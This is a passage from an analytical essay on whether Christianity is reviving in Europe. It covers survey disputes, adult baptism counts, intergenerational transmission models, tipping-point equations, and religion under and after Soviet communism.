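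The society also commissioned a repeat survey from YouGov, again with about 13,000 respondents, and said it would run random-sample surveys with other companies. Psephizo's *What has happened to the Quiet Revival?* quotes the society as planning to use the same method with the safeguards in place. The society hoped to report in autumn 2026 but does not seem to have published results by 4 December. A result near 8% would suggest that the whole rise was an artefact. A higher result would still need confirmation from a random sample, since even honest volunteers can differ from the population.

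### What random samples find

The British Social Attitudes survey picks households at random from a national list of postal addresses, so nobody can volunteer for it. In May 2026, NatCen's *No revival in sight* reported that 5% of adults in the autumn 2025 wave attended a Christian service weekly, down from 8% in 2018. Among adults under 35, the share was 4%, and it had stayed between 3% and 5% every year since 2017.

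The survey switched from face-to-face interviews to online questionnaires in 2020, which weakens the comparison with 2018. People may find it easier to admit online that they do not go to church, so some of the fall from 8% to 5% could reflect more honest answers. The switch would not hide a revival in more recent years, however, because the method has stayed much the same since 2020 and attendance among the young has barely changed.

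Attendance fell most among people aged 70 and over, whose weekly attendance halved from 18% in 2017 to 9% in 2025. NatCen suggests that if some congregations now look younger, it is probably because they have lost older members. The fall does not seem to be explained entirely by people who attend less ageing into the group. If half of the group in 2025 had joined it since 2017 and kept the 8% attendance of those then aged 55 to 69, and the other half had kept their old 18%, the overall rate would be 13%. Some elderly churchgoers therefore probably stopped attending during the pandemic and never went back, unless the new questionnaire accounts for the gap.

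After the withdrawal, the Bible Society argued that young people who identify as Christian practise more than older ones. NatCen's figures partly support this, since 26% of Christians under 35 attend at least monthly, compared with 20% of those aged 55 and over. But a similar gap existed before the pandemic, when both figures were higher. Only 25% of adults under 35 call themselves Christian, compared with 52% of those aged 55 and over. Together, these figures imply that about 6.5% of all adults under 35 are Christians who attend at least monthly, compared with about 10% of those aged 55 and over. When people who never attend stop calling themselves Christian, the attendance rate among the remaining Christians rises even if nobody has started going to church.

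Affiliation is still falling too. Pew found that Christian identification among adults under 35 fell from 37% in early 2018 to 28% in summer 2025 in the Labour Force Survey, which typically interviews more than 50,000 people a quarter. Lewis notes on Premier Christian News that critics have questioned the survey's reliability after a series of errors by the statistics office that compiles it, but the 28% figure is close to the 25% in the British Social Attitudes survey.

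Random samples can detect an increase when there is one. Christian Today's *Is religion making a comeback among young Americans?* describes a 2026 Pew survey in which 41% of Americans aged 18 to 22 attended services monthly, compared with 27% of those aged about 23 to 26. Pew says this could be "a turning point or a blip". Many 18- to 22-year-olds still live with their parents or only recently left home, and just 36% call religion very important, so their attendance may partly be a family habit they will drop. No British random-sample survey shows anything similar.

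### Adult baptisms and missing infants

The best evidence for a revival in Western Europe comes from counts of baptisms in France, which bogus survey respondents cannot inflate. The Catholic Church there baptized 4,124 adults at Easter 2016 and 4,468 in 2020. After a dip during the pandemic, the number rose to 7,135 in 2024, 10,384 in 2025 and 13,234 in 2026, according to the bishops' annual count, *Enquête 2026* (2026). In 2026, 42% of the adults baptized were aged 18 to 25.

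Adolescent baptisms also rose, from 7,404 in 2025 to 8,152 in 2026, with 89 dioceses reporting in both years, according to *Enquête “Catéchuménat 2026” sur les baptisés de Pâques* (2026). Growth before 2025 is harder to judge because only 55 dioceses reported in 2023 and 72 in 2024. The count is still incomplete because some dioceses have no office for adolescent candidates.

These numbers are small next to the loss of infant baptisms. French church statistics recorded roughly 400,000 baptisms in 2000, nearly all of young children, and about half as many by the early 2020s. Births fell far less over the same period. The drop of about 200,000 in annual baptisms is more than twenty times the increase of about 9,000 in annual adult baptisms since 2016. At the 2026 rate, the Church would baptize about 5,600 people from each birth cohort between the ages of 18 and 25, or about 0.7% of a cohort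 of about 800,000. *A baptismal renewal in French Catholicism?* (Religion Watch, 2026) summarizes an essay by the historian Guillaume Cuchet, who also concludes that adult baptisms come nowhere near compensating for the lost infant ones.

Belgium shows the same contrast on a smaller scale. Aleteia's *En Bélgica aumentan los bautismos en una Iglesia en declive* (2026) reports that adult baptisms rose from 229 in 2016 to 534 in 2025, while child baptisms fell from 50,867 to 27,666, a loss of about 76 child baptisms for each adult baptism gained. Mass attendance, which the Belgian bishops count on one Sunday each October, fell from 286,393 to 155,084 over the same years. It fell by about 10% in 2025 alone, when adult baptisms rose by almost half. Catholic Culture's *Germany sees increase in adult baptisms amid overall baptism decline* reports that adult Catholic baptisms in Germany rose by 28%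 to 2,650 in 2025, while total baptisms fell by more than 7,000.

The Church of England baptized 9,900 adults in 2025, which may be a record. Church Times gives 8,700 for 2024 and 7,400 for 2019, so adult baptisms rose by about 14% in the latest year and by a third over six years. Christian Today's *Adult baptisms rise by a third* wrongly presents the six-year increase as having happened in one year. Infant baptisms have more than halved since 2019, to 24,600. Adult attendance has grown every year since churches reopened but is still 17% below its 2019 level, so the growth so far is an incomplete recovery from the pandemic. A third of churches have no children attending in a typical week.

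How long converts stay is uncertain. The French bishops surveyed 850 recently baptized adults. About 90% said they attended Mass at least monthly, and 8% had dropped out of parish life. But the survey was voluntary and took place soon after baptism, and converts who had lost interest were less likely to reply. Cuchet describes considerable drop-out among converts, who often lack a Catholic family or community to support them, and notes that earlier French rebounds did not reverse the decline.

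### Immigrants, converts and people who came back

Cuchet names Christian immigration from outside Europe as one of three main causes of the French increase. The others are unbaptized people of Catholic descent searching for their roots, and the growing presence of Islam. Some young people react against Islam, while others try to match its fervour. The bishops' count does not record country of birth, so it cannot show directly how much each cause contributes.

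It does allow a rough limit on the effect of immigration. If none of the 4,468 adults baptized in 2020 were immigrants or their children, these groups would have to make up two thirds of the 13,234 baptized in 2026 for the number of other converts not to have grown. This seems unlikely, because baptisms rose in every church province and 29% of the candidates live in rural areas, where few immigrants settle. Immigration probably contributes more to Mass attendance than to adult baptisms, since people from Catholic countries have usually been baptized as infants.

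The earlier decline also left more adults eligible for baptism, because fewer parents had their children baptized. The unbaptized share of French people aged 18 to 25 probably grew by a quarter or a third in ten years. That explains a little of the rise in adult baptisms, but they more than tripled, so a larger share of unbaptized adults must be choosing baptism.

Few of these converts are returning to a practice they gave up, since lapsed Catholics have mostly been baptized already. About 45% report a Christian background, and about as many report none or have no known religious background. Adult confirmations are a better measure of return. Most adults who seek confirmation in France were baptized as children and later stopped practising, often in adolescence, or never learned much about the faith. The number of adults seeking confirmation rose from 4,221 in 2020 to 11,218 in 2025, slightly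 more than that year's adult baptisms. Some lapsed Catholics are therefore returning without external pressure, but adult baptisms and confirmations together came to about 21,600 in 2025, roughly a tenth of the fall in annual baptisms since 2000.

Because of immigration, figures for religion as a whole in Britain understate the decline of Christianity. NatCen finds that growing participation in other religions, especially among younger people, has offset part of the long-term fall in Christian observance. The 49% of British adults who belong to a religion include Muslims, Hindus and Sikhs, many of them from families that arrived after church attendance had begun to fall. Only 25% of adults under 35 identify as Christian.

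## How a decline sustains itself across generations

A fall in churchgoing can outlast the adults who stopped going, because their children grow up without the habit. Whether a decline lasts therefore depends heavily on whether parents pass on their religion. Voas and Storm, in *The transmission of religious values*, rank this far above any other influence on how religious a person becomes.

### How often parents succeed

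In Britain, religious parents pass on their religion about half the time. *Religion in Britain* (Voas and Crockett, 2005) bases this estimate on two large surveys and finds that nonreligious parents almost always raise nonreligious children. One of the surveys covered 10,500 households over 14 years, according to WWRN's *Study refutes faith in silent majority*, a news report on the research. Two parents with strong beliefs had a 50-50 chance of raising a believer, and children with only one such parent were much less likely to believe. The Conversation's *Hard Evidence: is Christianity dying in Britain?* compares this to radioactive decay and gives institutional religion in Britain a half-life of one generation.

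Belief was no easier to pass on than churchgoing. Voas and Crockett found that belief in Britain had eroded at the same rate as affiliation and attendance. Many researchers had thought instead that Europeans were "believing without belonging", keeping their faith while leaving their churches. If Voas and Crockett are right, Britain has no large reserve of private believers like the one Froese describes in Soviet Russia.

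Rates for affiliation are similar when adults report how they were raised. Peped's *Extract* (2018) cites the British Social Attitudes survey, in which 45% of people raised as Christians now have no religion, while 95% of those raised without a religion still have none.

Most people who leave their religion do so young. Christian Today's *New study uncovers why some people leave their childhood faith* reports American data from Pew showing that 85% of adults who had changed or left their religion did so by the age of 30, and 46% before adulthood. These figures somewhat overstate how early people switch, since younger respondents have not yet had time to switch late, but they help explain why a generation's level of religion changes so little after early adulthood.

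The typical change in religious attendance from parent to child is small. In *The Intergenerational Transmission of Religious Service Attendance*, Storm and Voas (2012) used a survey of nearly 60,000 people in 40 countries, who reported how often they attended services and how often their parents had attended when the respondents were children. About 46.5% attended less than their parents had, and 21.9% attended more. Average attendance fell from a little less than monthly to a few times a year. People may misremember their parents' churchgoing, but Storm and Voas argue that those who exaggerate their own attendance probably exaggerate their parents' too, so the comparison should be more reliable than either figure alone.

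### Fuzzy fidelity and the secular transition

Small steps away from religion leave many people somewhere between devout and secular. Voas calls their loose attachment "fuzzy fidelity" in *The Rise and Fall of Fuzzy Fidelity in Europe* (2009). Such people might marry in church, attend at Christmas and believe in "something out there", but religion plays little part in their lives.

Voas measured the size of this group by defining who counts as religious and who counts as secular, then classifying everyone else as fuzzy. Religious people rate their religiousness at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and they either attend services at least monthly or rate the importance of religion at 6 or higher. Secular people rate both their religiousness and the importance of religion at 2 or lower, and they attend services and pray on major holidays at most. In the European Social Survey of 2002–03,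 about half the population across the continent was fuzzy. On average, 62% of fuzzy respondents said they belonged to a religion, but only 19% placed the importance of religion in the upper half of the scale.

Voas's model of the secular transition assumes that people stop being religious more quickly than they start being wholly secular. It begins with a population that is 95% religious, 4% fuzzy and 1% secular. The religious share falls slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again, and the secular share rises in a similar pattern slightly later. The fuzzy share, which is everyone else, grows for several generations and then shrinks.

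No survey covers the two centuries that a transition takes, so Voas compared people born in different decades, which gave him about 60 years of change for each country. He then placed each country where it best fitted the curve, with Greece near the beginning and the Czech Republic near the end. These positions explain why younger generations contained more fuzzy people than older ones in Greece and Italy but slightly fewer in Sweden and the Czech Republic.

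Voas also uses the model to predict that the number of people loosely attached to religion will fall soon after secular people outnumber religious ones. By 2002 this was already happening in France, Norway, Sweden, Hungary and the Czech Republic. Some scholars instead see these people as customers whom churches could win back, as Bibby and Archambault did in Quebec.

### The three stages in 111 countries

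Voas combined practice, belief and affiliation into a single score. Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues separated them in *The three stages of religious decline around the world* (2025), the study behind Pew's finding that participation in religion falls first, then its importance to people, and then belonging.

The study's basic measure was the gap, in each country, between adults aged 40 and over and adults under 40 in the shares who attended services weekly, called religion very important in their lives, and identified with a religion. The study also combined the three national percentages into an index and used it to rank the countries from most to least religious. The most religious countries had age gaps mainly in participation, those in the middle had gaps in all three measures, and the least religious had gaps mainly in belonging.

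The stages are unevenly spaced. Stolz and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each measure and compared the midpoints. The midpoint for importance comes soon after the one for participation, and the midpoint for belonging follows after a gap about two and a half times as long. They say that in Europe participation began to fall in the nineteenth century and belonging only in the 1960s. Quebec went through the stages in the same order, but much faster.

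The ranking is not separate evidence for the order, because the index contains the same three measures that the curves describe. Weekly attendance is also a stricter standard than naming any religion, so it would tend to reach low levels sooner. The age gaps are more informative, and the order held when the researchers tried other cut-offs and repeated the analysis on a different set of surveys from 58 countries.

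A larger difficulty is that a comparison of countries today describes change over time only if Senegal is now roughly where Denmark once was and will follow it. To test this, Stolz and colleagues examined 17 countries that had taken part in at least five waves of surveys since 1981. The longest record covers only about 40 years, so they assumed that every country moves at the same constant speed and joined the records end to end. The stages appeared in the expected order, and the transition was estimated to take close to 250 years. But the fit for belonging was poor, and South Africa became more religious on all three measures.

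Stolz and colleagues caution that the assumption of one shared path could be wrong and that changes in state policy, nationalist conflict or independence movements could interrupt a transition. Countries with Muslim majorities have so far shown only the first two stages, and nobody knows whether they will reach the third.

### Is it really one process?

Some sociologists doubted that Europe had a common trend. Andrew Greeley pointed out in 2003 that religion had increased in Russia, declined in Britain and stayed about the same in the traditionally Catholic countries. He called secularization "patently a useless theory". Laurence Iannaccone also found very different national trends using people's recollections of their childhoods.

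Voas found that younger generations were less religious than older ones in all 21 European countries he analysed, which is good evidence against the claim that religious change had no common direction. Between people born in the late 1920s and those born in the early 1980s, religiosity fell by an average of one point on his scale, and in two thirds of the countries the fall was within about a quarter of a point of that average.

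It is harder to show that all of these countries are going through one process. France has lost few religious people in recent decades, and the growth in its secular group has come from the fuzzy one. Denmark has fewer secular people than the model predicts. Ireland and Spain have secularized faster than the curve predicts, and Austria and Italy more slowly. The more freely a researcher can choose each country's starting date and speed, the less a good fit proves, because many smooth declines would then match some part of a long S-shaped curve.

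Other tests have had mixed results. Stolz describes one study in which the United States matched the model's predictions almost exactly, and another in which West Germany fitted the model very well but East Germany did not. Russia and several other post-communist countries are also exceptions. *Modeling Fuzzy Fidelity* (2022) compares a computer simulation of Voas's theory with nine waves of the European Social Survey. The simulation matched the data best when each generation passed on less religion because of its social surroundings.

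None of this work establishes what starts a transition. Modernization is the usual explanation, but richer countries also have more schooling, more cities and larger welfare states, and comparisons between countries cannot easily separate their effects. Without a known trigger, the model mainly describes the path that declines have usually taken, and it cannot show that a country on that path must stay on it.

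### What children see their parents do

One suggested explanation for why religious parents so often fail to pass on their faith is that their children see too few credibility-enhancing displays, which are actions that support what people say and are hard to fake. Although children cannot check whether God exists, they can see whether their parents give up Sunday mornings for church. If a father says church matters but doesn't go, his children have a reason to doubt that it does.

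Stolz and colleagues connect this idea to the secular transition. As medicine, welfare and other secular services improve, parents have less practical need for religion. They may go on teaching it to their children but stop acting on it, and the children become less religious than their parents. This would explain why religious participation falls before the importance people give religion and their sense of belonging to it. It also fits Quebec, where schools went on teaching the catechism after most parents had stopped going to Mass.

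The evidence from families only partly supports the idea. Children are more likely to become churchgoers if both parents attend than if only one does, as it predicts. But Storm and Voas found that children's attendance rose in a straight line with their parents' attendance, with no extra effect in the most observant homes, where the displays were strongest. The 2025 study could not test the mechanism because it compared national percentages and did not follow families. Churchgoing parents also give their children religious friends and a weekly routine, which may matter as much as proof of sincerity.

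### Why restoring the old rates would restore the old level

A simple calculation shows how low transmission rates can drive a long decline. Suppose that half of religious parents' children become religious, roughly as in Britain, and 5% of nonreligious parents' children do. Assume also that couples are either both religious or both nonreligious, and that all families are the same size. If a share *r* of one generation is religious, the share in the next is 0.5*r* + 0.05(1 − *r*).

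A population that starts at 90% religious falls to about 46% after one generation, 25% after two and 16% after three, without any adult changing their mind. The decline slows because fewer children grow up in religious homes, and because a few children from the growing number of secular homes become religious. The religious share levels off at about 9%, where as many children from secular homes become religious as children from religious homes become secular.

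The decline depends entirely on the two rates staying low, although it looks self-sustaining. Suppose that before the decline they were 95% and 45%, which would have kept the religious share of the population at 90% indefinitely. If those rates returned after three generations, the share would climb from 16% to 53%, then 72%, then 81%, and eventually return to 90%. The decline would reverse once its cause was removed, so there is no hysteresis.

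Recovery could still be very slow. The population would also have stayed at 90% religious if 98% of children of religious parents had stayed religious and 18% of children from secular homes had joined. But if those rates returned after the decline, the religious share would reach only 52% after three generations. A researcher with 60 years of surveys might well conclude that the decline was irreversible even though the share was already rising. If all children of religious parents stayed religious but nobody from a secular home joined, the share would stay wherever it had fallen. Religious groups that accept few converts may be close to that case, although they can still grow by having more children.

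The full recovery is hard to believe because it assumes that 45% of children from secular homes would become religious even when five adults in six are not. When 90% of people were religious, such children had religious friends, teachers and neighbours, and probably later married religious people. Few would have those ties in a population that is 16% religious. A decline generally persists after its original cause has gone only if the rates at which children become religious depend on how many other people practise.

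### Parents and surroundings

There is good evidence that national culture affects how often people attend church, apart from their parents' influence. Storm and Voas compared Britons and Americans whose parents had attended equally often. The Americans scored about 1.6 points higher on the attendance scale, and the gap was almost the same whether the parents had never gone or had gone every week. Parents had as much influence in secular countries as in religious ones, but children in secular countries attended less at every level of parental attendance. Across 40 countries, parents and national culture had about equal influence.

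Jonathan Kelley and Nan Dirk de Graaf concluded in 1997, from data on 15 countries, that parents mattered more in secular countries, perhaps because devout parents there made a special effort to offset their secular surroundings. Voas and Storm re-examined the evidence and found no substantial difference in parents' influence. They also found that, in a 2008 survey of 48 European countries, people in more secular regions were less likely to name faith as a quality that children should learn at home, even if they called religion very important in their own lives. Secular surroundings therefore seem to weaken parents' wish to pass on religion as well as their children's readiness to accept it.

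If each child had a 50% chance of copying a parent's religion or lack of it, and otherwise copied a random member of the parents' generation, the religious share of the population would stay the same, whatever its level. A society that was 90% religious would stay at 90%, and one that a temporary pressure had lowered to 16% would stay at 16% after the pressure ended. Returning to its earlier level would take an equal pressure in the other direction.

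### A tipping point

The resistance to recovery is greater still if people conform strongly to the majority. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, built a general economic model of yes-or-no choices in which each person's decision depends on what others do. Applied to churchgoing, its central equation is

*m* = tanh(*h* + *Jm*)

Here *m* is the average choice, where +1 means everyone practises and −1 means nobody does, so the share who practise is (1 + *m*)/2. The private pull towards practice, apart from what others do, is *h*, which is negative when people would on balance rather stay away. *J* measures how strongly people want to match others. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and +1, appears because individual tastes differ at random. *Collective behaviours in the stock market* (2014) gives the equation with a further parameter for how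 much tastes vary, which is set to 1 here.

Each solution of the equation is a level of practice that sustains itself, because people who expect that level make choices that produce it. If *J* is below 1, there is only one such level for each value of *h*, and practice rises and falls smoothly with the private pull. If *J* is above 1, there can be two stable levels, and a society's starting point determines which one it reaches. With *J* = 1.5, the levels are as follows.

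| Private pull *h* | Share practising, from a religious start | Share practising, from a secular start |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 3% | 3% |
| −0.2 | 82% | 4% |
| 0 | 93% | 7% |
| +0.2 | 96% | 18% |
| +0.3 | 97% | 97% |

As *h* falls from 0 to −0.2, practice in a religious society drops only 11 points from 93%, because most people still have practising neighbours. Just below −0.21, the religious majority collapses and practice drops to about 4%. The collapse shows hysteresis, in that returning *h* to 0 raises practice to only 7%, and the majority comes back only when *h* rises above about +0.21.

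The push needed in either direction is fairly small. If people ignored each other, raising *h* from 0 to 0.21 would increase the share who practise from 50% to only about 60%. The collapse comes from social influence. *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009) makes the same general point, that models of choice without social influence cannot account for tipping points.

It is uncertain how well this model describes religion. The value of 1.5 is only an illustration, and if the true *J* for churchgoing is below 1, there is no tipping point. This version of the model also assumes that everyone influences everyone else equally. Real believers often live among other believers, so a devout village or neighbourhood can keep practising after the country around it has stopped, which may make the national decline look gradual. The secular transition's smooth curves over two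 centuries do not look like a sudden collapse, although the declines in Quebec and the Netherlands in the 1960s come closer to one.

### The shock that comes first

Declines as fast as those two must begin with a period effect, as the Montreal figures showed. If adult life lasts about 60 years, cohort replacement can lower attendance by at most about 8 points in five years.

Not every country had such a shock. In *Generations of decline*, Crockett and Voas (2006) describe Britain's loss of religion as overwhelmingly generational and reject both the Second World War and the 1960s as its main cause. The Netherlands is a mixed case. Storm and Voas found that the Dutch generation gap in religiosity was widest for people born in the 1950s, who were children and teenagers when many adults stopped going to church. The same shock may therefore have affected adults directly and also changed how the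 next generation grew up.

A period effect lasts only if something sustains it. In the two-rate example, if half of the churchgoers quit but the rates stayed at 95% and 45%, practice would fall from 90% to 45% and then recover to about 68% in the next generation. But parents who quit also stop showing their children that religion matters, which lowers the first rate, and the children have fewer religious friends, which lowers both.

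When there is a tipping point, the size of the fall also affects whether practice recovers. Suppose that *J* is 1.5, that a temporary shock pushes *h* well below −0.21, and that people gradually adjust to what others are doing. If *h* returns to 0 while more than half of the population still practises, practice climbs back to 93%. If the shock lasts until fewer than half do, practice keeps falling to 7% even after the shock ends.

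In the equation, a drop in *h* has the same effect whether people prefer to spend Sundays on other things or fear losing their jobs. But *h* is easier to restore in the second case, because a government can abolish a penalty in a day but cannot so quickly reverse a new preference for Sunday sport. Forced declines could therefore reverse more often than voluntary ones, even if choosing a change freely did nothing in itself to make it last.

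## What communist coercion suppressed and what returned

The penalties for practising religion disappeared across communist Europe within a few years around 1990. What could return depended on whether those penalties had changed people's public behaviour, their private beliefs, or what their children learned.

### What each instrument changed

Closing places of worship reduced religious practice regardless of what people believed. The largest Soviet campaigns came in the early 1930s and early 1960s. Froese cites estimates that Central Asia had 20,000 mosques in 1917 and fewer than 4,000 working ones by 1929. By 1935 Uzbekistan had only 60 registered mosques. A Muslim who stopped attending because he lived too far from a mosque had not necessarily lost his faith.

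The campaign against the clergy also mainly suppressed religious practice, since Orthodox believers cannot take communion without a priest. The state killed and imprisoned clergy, taxed them heavily from 1929, and restricted their voting rights until 1936. It controlled the remaining clergy by deciding their promotions and vetoing seminary admissions. Groups that depended less on clergy and buildings coped better. Froese describes evangelicals who disguised Sunday schools as birthday parties and turned choir practice into a youth meeting by putting a long meditation in the middle.

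Career penalties made people less willing to show their faith. According to Time's *Religion*, one of the atheist campaign's slogans was "No religious schoolteachers". A teacher who wanted to keep both her faith and her job had to hide her faith, so her pupils never saw an educated adult practise it.

Atheist schooling targeted belief. The League of Militant Atheists, the main campaigning organization before the Second World War, claimed 5.67 million members in 1932, about three times as many as the Communist Party, though Froese doubts the figure. One Russian grammar book made pupils recite that a mullah does not understand the Koran and reads prayers for money. Such lessons seem to have produced more ignorance of religion than conviction about atheism. In Central Asia, a change of alphabet cut young people off from religious literature in Arabic script. Many Muslims there practised in secret,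 so their children often grew up without learning Islam's most basic teachings, although a vague Muslim identity survived.

Some of the pressure had the opposite of its intended effect. Freeze (2012), in *Subversive Atheism*, argues that early Soviet policy enabled a religious upsurge in the 1920s. Reactance, the motive to restore a threatened freedom, may partly explain this.

### Why practice can fall further than belief

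Kuran's theory of preference falsification explains how this pressure could empty the churches without changing many minds. As *Coupled catastrophes* (2014) describes the theory, people get "reputational utility" from the position they declare in public and "integrity utility" from declaring something close to their private preference. They choose the public position with the highest total utility.

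Suppose 80 of a village's 100 adults want to attend church, and missing it would bother each of them by a different amount, from 1 to 80. Without a penalty, all 80 attend. If the state introduces a penalty that would bother everyone by 60, only the 20 people who would mind missing church more than that still go. Attendance has fallen by three quarters without any fall in belief. If the state then abolishes the penalty, all 80 can return the following Sunday.

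Other people's choices can make these changes more sudden, as in the tipping-point model. A lone churchgoer stands out more than one of eighty, so the pressure on those who still attend grows as others stop going. According to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), Kuran also emphasizes that such feedback can produce more than one equilibrium.

But if the penalty lasts for a generation, many of the 80 will die without passing on their belief. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) credits Kuran with recognizing that persistent falsification eventually corrupts private knowledge. In the paper's formal model, stigma stops people from forming independent views, until "there is little left to falsify". Soviet children whose parents had hidden their faith were telling the truth when they said they had no religion.

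### The 1937 census

The best evidence on belief under Stalin comes from a census that his government suppressed. Corley (1994), in *Believers' Responses to the 1937 and 1939 Soviet Censuses*, reports that Stalin himself had a question on religion added for everyone aged 16 and over. Census takers were told to record what people now considered themselves to be, not the faith they or their parents had officially held under the tsars. On the morning of the census, Pravda predicted that the number of religious people would be "very insignificant".

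| Answer | Adults | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Believer | 55,277,049 | 56.2% |
| Nonbeliever | 42,243,214 | 42.9% |
| No answer | 890,869 | 0.9% |

Twenty years after the revolution, a majority of adults told a government official that they were believers. Public religion had shrunk far more than belief. About 41.6 million of the believers were Orthodox, and the 4,200 Orthodox churches left in 1941 amounted to roughly one for every 10,000 of them. The census also counted just 31,298 clergy, including retired clergy and dependants, or about one for every 5,000 people in a population of about 160 million. Some clergy probably gave another occupation to avoid the taxes on clergy.

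The share of people who said they were believers fell from 93% among those aged 70 and over to 52% among those in their thirties and 35% among those aged 16 to 19. Atheist schooling can't fully explain this pattern, because people in their thirties had spent most or all of their childhood under the tsars, and nearly half of them still said they did not believe. Many must have changed their minds as adults, hidden their belief, or never had much. Younger people also had more to lose from an honest answer, so the age differences reflect both real generational change and fear.

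The fear was considerable, and rumours circulated that the state would tax or deport believers and expel their children from school. Other rumours encouraged people to declare belief by promising that the government would open churches if enough believers registered, but these would have appealed mainly to people who wanted a church. Corley thinks the results were accurate within the normal margin for such a large survey. Pew Research Center's *Religious Belief and National Belonging in Central and Eastern Europe* (2017), however, notes that persecution may have lowered the number of declared believers. On balance, the errors probably did lower the count, so 56% is better treated as a minimum than as an estimate.

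The government annulled the census in September 1937 and purged the officials who had run it. No later Soviet census asked about religion. Soviet sociologists studied religion between 1960 and 1989, but Klimova and Molostova explain that they had to propose ways of imposing atheism on the people they studied, so believers had little reason to be frank with them. There is therefore no reliable data series on belief between 1937 and the last years of the Soviet Union, and nobody can say with confidence how far belief had fallen by the time the coercion ended.

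### High affiliation and low attendance in 18 countries

Between June 2015 and July 2016, Pew interviewed more than 25,000 adults face to face in 18 countries of Central and Eastern Europe, all of them formerly communist except Greece. In the median country, 86% of adults believed in God, and the share was below half only in Estonia and the Czech Republic. In 13 of the 18 countries, fewer than one adult in ten had no religion.

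Attendance was much lower, with a median of 10% of Orthodox Christians and 25% of Catholics attending church weekly. The share among all adults could be lower still, since these figures cover only members of each group.

| Country | Believe in God | Belong to the largest church | Members of that church who attend weekly | Call religion very important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 99% | 89% (Orthodox) | 17% | 50% |
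| Romania | 95% | 86% (Orthodox) | 21% | 50% |
| Greece | 92% | 90% (Orthodox) | 17% | 55% |
| Russia | 75% | 71% (Orthodox) | 6% | 15% |
| Lithuania | 76% | 75% (Catholic) | 10% | 16% |
| Czech Republic | 29% | 21% (Catholic) | 22% | 7% |

Greece never had communist rule, yet its Orthodox Christians attend church no more often than Georgia's and slightly less often than Romania's. Low weekly attendance therefore seems common in Orthodox countries and is not by itself a sign of lasting damage from communism. However, Russia's attendance is well below Greece's, and the gap is even wider in how important people consider religion. Seventy years of communist rule cannot fully explain this, because Georgia was under it for nearly as long.

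The end of coercion did not bring religion back everywhere. The share of Czechs who called themselves Catholic fell from 44% in 1991 to 21% in 2015. In Lithuania, the share of adults attending church at least monthly fell from 35% in 1993 to 25% in 2004, according to another survey series that Pew cites. Pew suggests that Catholics in countries such as Hungary and Poland had kept their identity under communism, which left less room for a revival. This does not explain the Czech decline. Czechs briefly became more open to religion when communism fell, but the evidence suggests this was mostly a political statement against the old regime. Many Czechs had also resented the Catholic Church as a partner of foreign rulers long before 1948, and about 1.5 million left it after the First World War.

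### Russia since 1991

Religious affiliation in Russia rose steeply between 1991 and 2008. The International Social Survey Programme found that the share of Russians who were Orthodox grew from 31% to 72%, while the share with no religion fell from 61% to 18%. Pew's 2015–16 survey found 71% Orthodox and 15% with no religion, so the rise had ended by then but had not reversed.

These figures depend on how interviewers ask about religion. Both surveys showed people a list of religions and asked which one was theirs. The European Social Survey first asks whether people have a religion, and between 2006 and 2012 it found that only 40% to 50% of Russians were Orthodox. It seems that about a quarter of the population will choose Orthodoxy from a list but will not say they have a religion when asked that first. The difference in wording cannot explain the rise since 1991, but it shows that many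 Russians' affiliation is quite weak.

Church attendance hardly changed among religiously affiliated adults. The New Russia Barometer, another repeated survey, found that 11% of them attended at least monthly in 1993 and 12% in 2007. If affiliation grew from half of all adults to four fifths over those years, monthly churchgoers would have grown from about 5.5% to 9.6% of all adults, a real increase but from a very low level.

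| Measure | Late Soviet period or soon after | Later | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation: Orthodox | 31% in 1991 | 71% in 2015–16 | Large |
| Importance: religion at least somewhat important | 44%, for respondents' families when they were growing up | 57%, for respondents themselves in 2015–16 | Modest |
| Practice: affiliated adults attending monthly | 11% in 1993 | 12% in 2007 | Little or none |

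The affiliation figure is close to the 76% that one encyclopedia of world religions estimates for 1900. The importance row is less certain because it relies on respondents' memories of childhood, and many of them grew up outside the Soviet period. The table omits belief in God because there is no reliable baseline. In 2015–16, 75% believed, compared with 56% in 1937, but the 1937 figure covers the whole Soviet Union and comes from a different question, asked during Stalin's terror.

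Russia's decline in religious affiliation therefore reversed, while its decline in practice lasted. Preference falsification predicts that people who had stayed away from church out of fear would return quickly, but few did. Either most of those who had wanted to attend had died without passing on the habit, or fewer had wanted to than the full churches of the past suggest. Froese reports that Russian church attendance was already low by European standards in the early nineteenth century, when the Church had the state's full support and little reason to win people over.

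The same encyclopedia allows a rough comparison across the Soviet republics. In Russia, Georgia and Uzbekistan, the main religion had regained by 1995 about half the membership it had lost by 1970. The share regained was about 70% in Lithuania and only 15% in Kazakhstan, where the arrival of many Russians had lowered the Muslim share of the population. These estimates are not very reliable. They show no Orthodox recovery in Moldova by 1995, although 92% of Moldovans told Pew twenty years later that they were Orthodox.

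### The missing age gap

In most countries younger adults are less religious than older ones, but the 2025 study of three stages of decline found only small age differences on all three measures in post-communist countries with Orthodox or Muslim majorities, such as Russia, Serbia, Georgia and Tajikistan. In some of these countries, younger people are more religious than older people. Catholic and Protestant post-communist countries mostly follow the usual three-stage sequence.

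Stolz and colleagues suggest two causes: communist governments suppressed religion, and a nationalist religious revival followed after 1990. Suppression can hide a decline. Suppose, for example, that without communism 60% of older adults and 45% of younger ones would have called religion important. If atheist schooling lowered the older group by 15 points and the younger group grew up too late to experience it, both would now be at 45%, and a survey would find no age gap despite the underlying secular trend.

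Communist suppression alone cannot explain the difference, because the Czech Republic and Lithuania also had communist governments and still show the ordinary pattern, in which younger people are less religious than older people. A nationalist revival has been proposed as an explanation, since it could have raised religiosity among the young in the east but not in the west. But the eastern countries also have different religious traditions from the western ones, and most of them had belonged to the Soviet Union, where communist rule lasted longest. With so few countries and so many overlapping differences, a comparison of age gaps cannot show that nationalism was the cause.

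Stolz and colleagues call their explanation "post-hoc", meaning they proposed it after seeing the result. They also added a separate term for these countries to their overall model, which lets the model fit the exception without explaining it. But because they describe the revival as temporary, their explanation predicts that the next generation of Russians and Georgians will be less religious than people now in their thirties.

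### Suppressed religion or a new national identity

The rise in affiliation could mean that people who had always felt Orthodox were now free to say so. It could also mean that people who had lost one national identity when the Soviet Union collapsed found another in Orthodoxy.

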